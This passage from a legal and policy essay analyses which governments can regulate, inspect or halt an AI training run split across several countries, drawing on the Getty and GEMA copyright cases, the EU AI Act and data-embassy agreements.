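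GEMA could show that the model output whole passages of lyrics, while Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the works in the case. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and the experts in the English case thought that repeated training data was the main cause of memorisation. Under the English judge's reasoning, a model that contains a copy could be an infringing copy, so a claimant with evidence like GEMA's might succeed against a model downloaded in Britain.

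Training abroad wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem in Munich. OpenAI could stop storing the lyrics in Germany by moving the servers that run its models out of the country, but it would still have to prevent ChatGPT from delivering the lyrics to German users.

The EU's highest court may take a similar view of what chatbots produce. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in a case about news articles, an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

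### Three bases of jurisdiction

A country can claim authority over a training run on three main grounds.

A country can regulate what people do on its territory, including copying pictures, running a datacenter and drawing power from the grid. Getty's first claim depended on this territorial authority. When a training run is spread across several countries, each country has authority over the part that takes place on its territory.

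A country can set conditions for products and services offered on its market even if the company made them elsewhere. Getty's trade mark claim partly succeeded because British users received images with Getty watermarks, and the Munich order protects GEMA against the delivery of lyrics to users in Germany.

**Who the developer is or who controls it.** A country can give orders to its own companies and citizens about what they do abroad. US export controls on Chinese companies apply this ground to foreign customers instead, since they depend on where the customer is headquartered. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities obtain data that American cloud providers control, even when it is stored in other countries.

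Getty could sue Stability in an English court because Stability is a British company, but British copyright law still didn't apply to copying abroad. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2011, in a case about *Star Wars* helmets, that English courts can hear claims under foreign copyright law against a defendant within their jurisdiction. So Getty might have been able to ask the English court to apply US copyright law, but it brought its US claim in America.

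The EU AI Act mainly uses the second ground. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The 10^25-FLOP presumption in Article 51 therefore applies to a model that an American company trains entirely in Wisconsin and offers in the EU. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, except for some open-source models.

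Recital 106 extends the same idea to copyright. Under it, anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training where copyright rules are weaker.

The recital isn't binding by itself. Recitals explain why the EU passed a law and can help courts interpret it, but the Court of Justice has held that they can't override the articles. The binding duty is in Article 53, which doesn't mention training abroad. It requires AI model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for respecting copyright owners' decisions to opt out of text and data mining.

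A company could therefore argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying in Wisconsin, so a policy of complying with EU law needn't cover that copying. The Commission could reply that Article 53 sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, and that under recital 106 the condition applies wherever the training took place. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, but the Commission's reading seems stronger, because a policy limited to copying inside the EU would require almost nothing of a company that trains elsewhere.

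Even on the Commission's reading, the copying in Wisconsin wouldn't infringe EU copyright. The Commission could fine the company for lacking a proper policy, but the AI Act gives copyright owners no right to damages.

### A run in Wisconsin, England and the United Arab Emirates

Suppose a US company trains one model with a third of its chips in each of these places and plans to sell it in the EU. The table shows what each government could do in principle, though the government would still need legal grounds for each step.

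| Authorities | Whom they could ask for information | Where they could stop work | Where they could seize equipment | Where they could bar the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | The company, about all three sites | Wisconsin directly, the other sites through orders to the company | Wisconsin | US |
| UK | The English site's operator, and the company if it is a party to a lawsuit | England | England | UK |
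| UAE | The local site's operator | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| EU | The company, about the whole model | Nowhere | Nowhere | EU |

The US has the widest authority because it can act on the first and third grounds. The president could use the Defense Production Act to demand information about the whole run. The chips in the UAE also need US export licences, and the US government could make reports or inspections there a condition of those licences.

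British officials have less authority, but enough to stop the English site in some circumstances. If the company was copying protected works there without permission, a court could order it to stop and hand over the copies. The court probably couldn't make the company hand over its GPUs on that basis, because the 1988 Act covers equipment only if it was specifically designed or adapted to copy a particular work. The data protection regulator could also demand information about personal data in the training set and order the company to stop using that data.

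The UAE can inspect or close the site on its territory, subject to its own laws and its agreements with the US. The EU has no site to inspect, but the Commission can demand documents about the model, evaluate it, fine the company, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. If the company gave up its plans to sell in the EU, the Commission would have little authority over the run.

If British authorities closed the English site, synchronous training would stop at the other two sites too, unless the company's software could drop the English site and continue, as Google's system for Gemini 2.5 does with failed slices. With such software, if the closure came halfway through a planned 90-day run, the remaining 45 days' work would take about 68 days at two thirds of the speed, so the run would finish about three weeks late.

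With low-communication training, the two remaining sites would at least finish their current round, and with Decoupled DiLoCo they might not stop at all. A synchronous run over these distances is harder to set up because it needs a great deal of undersea bandwidth. The delay is a smaller problem, since a signal from Wisconsin through England to the UAE and back takes at least 0.12 seconds, only 2% of a six-second step. Core Automation's run covered a greater distance on a much slower link, so a company training in three countries has good reason to choose low-communication training, which is also harder to stop.

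Seizing the English equipment wouldn't take the model away from the company either. With data parallelism, British authorities might obtain a full copy of the parameters (if they could decrypt it), but the company would still have copies in Wisconsin and the UAE. With pipeline parallelism, the company would lose the latest version of the layers held in England unless it kept a backup elsewhere.

To end the run completely, the three host governments would have to act together, or the US government would have to order the company to stop everywhere. If the developer were based in a fourth country that didn't want to intervene, cooperation between the hosts might be the only way.

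### Gaps or overlapping duties

Legal commentators disagree about whether training in several countries lets developers escape regulation or gives them more rules to follow. After the Getty judgment, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said that developers could avoid UK copyright by copying works elsewhere, but that copyright owners could still sue in the countries where the copying took place. Those countries' laws may be more lenient. American courts, for example, could decide that training is "fair use", which needs no licence.

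Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung emphasise the opposite effect in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argue that parts of the EU's AI rules are likely to influence products outside Europe, because complying everywhere can be cheaper for a company than maintaining separate versions. The argument applies especially well to training, since a developer can block an output in one country but can't easily remove the influence of particular training data for European users alone. If the company in the example respects European opt-outs, it will probably exclude the same works from the training data at all three sites.

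Both effects are real, but they apply to different kinds of rule. A company can avoid a rule about what happens at a site by moving the work, and dividing a run lets it move only the part the rule restricts. Rules about the market or the developer apply wherever the sites are, so they add up. The company in the example would have to satisfy the EU about its model, the US about its chips, and each host country about the local datacenter. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the EU can require a company to describe the whole run but can't send inspectors to Wisconsin to check the description.

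### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to separate the location of a datacenter from the law that applies to it. In a data embassy, a host country lets another state's law govern data on its territory, or promises not to search or seize that data. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the best-known example in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg datacenter, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part without permission. Estonia wanted its government to keep working if an attack or disaster destroyed its systems at home.

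Later plans also cover private companies. A 2018 law in Bahrain allows data that foreign cloud customers store there to remain under the law of their home country. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 with three versions of the idea. In the first, a foreign government would have a datacenter for its own use. In the second, a private operator would run a datacenter under an agreement with a foreign government. In the third, ordinary cloud customers' data in a Saudi datacenter could stay under a foreign country's law.

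If the UAE made the site in the example a data embassy of the US, UAE officials might lose the power to search it or seize its equipment, and American courts might gain the power to give orders there directly. That would make it easier for one government to inspect or stop the whole run. The effect on copyright would depend on the agreement. An ordinary embassy remains part of the host country's territory even though local police can't enter it, so a promise not to search the site wouldn't by itself make copying there subject to American law. The AI Act would apply as before, since it depends on where the company sells the model.

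Data embassies could also weaken oversight. If the host country gave up its right to inspect a site and the other government had no rules on AI training, neither would check what happened there. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance who may inspect the chips and who must report how much computation the chips perform. An agreement covering a third of a frontier training run would need such terms, though Estonia's didn't, because the datacenter was for storing government records.
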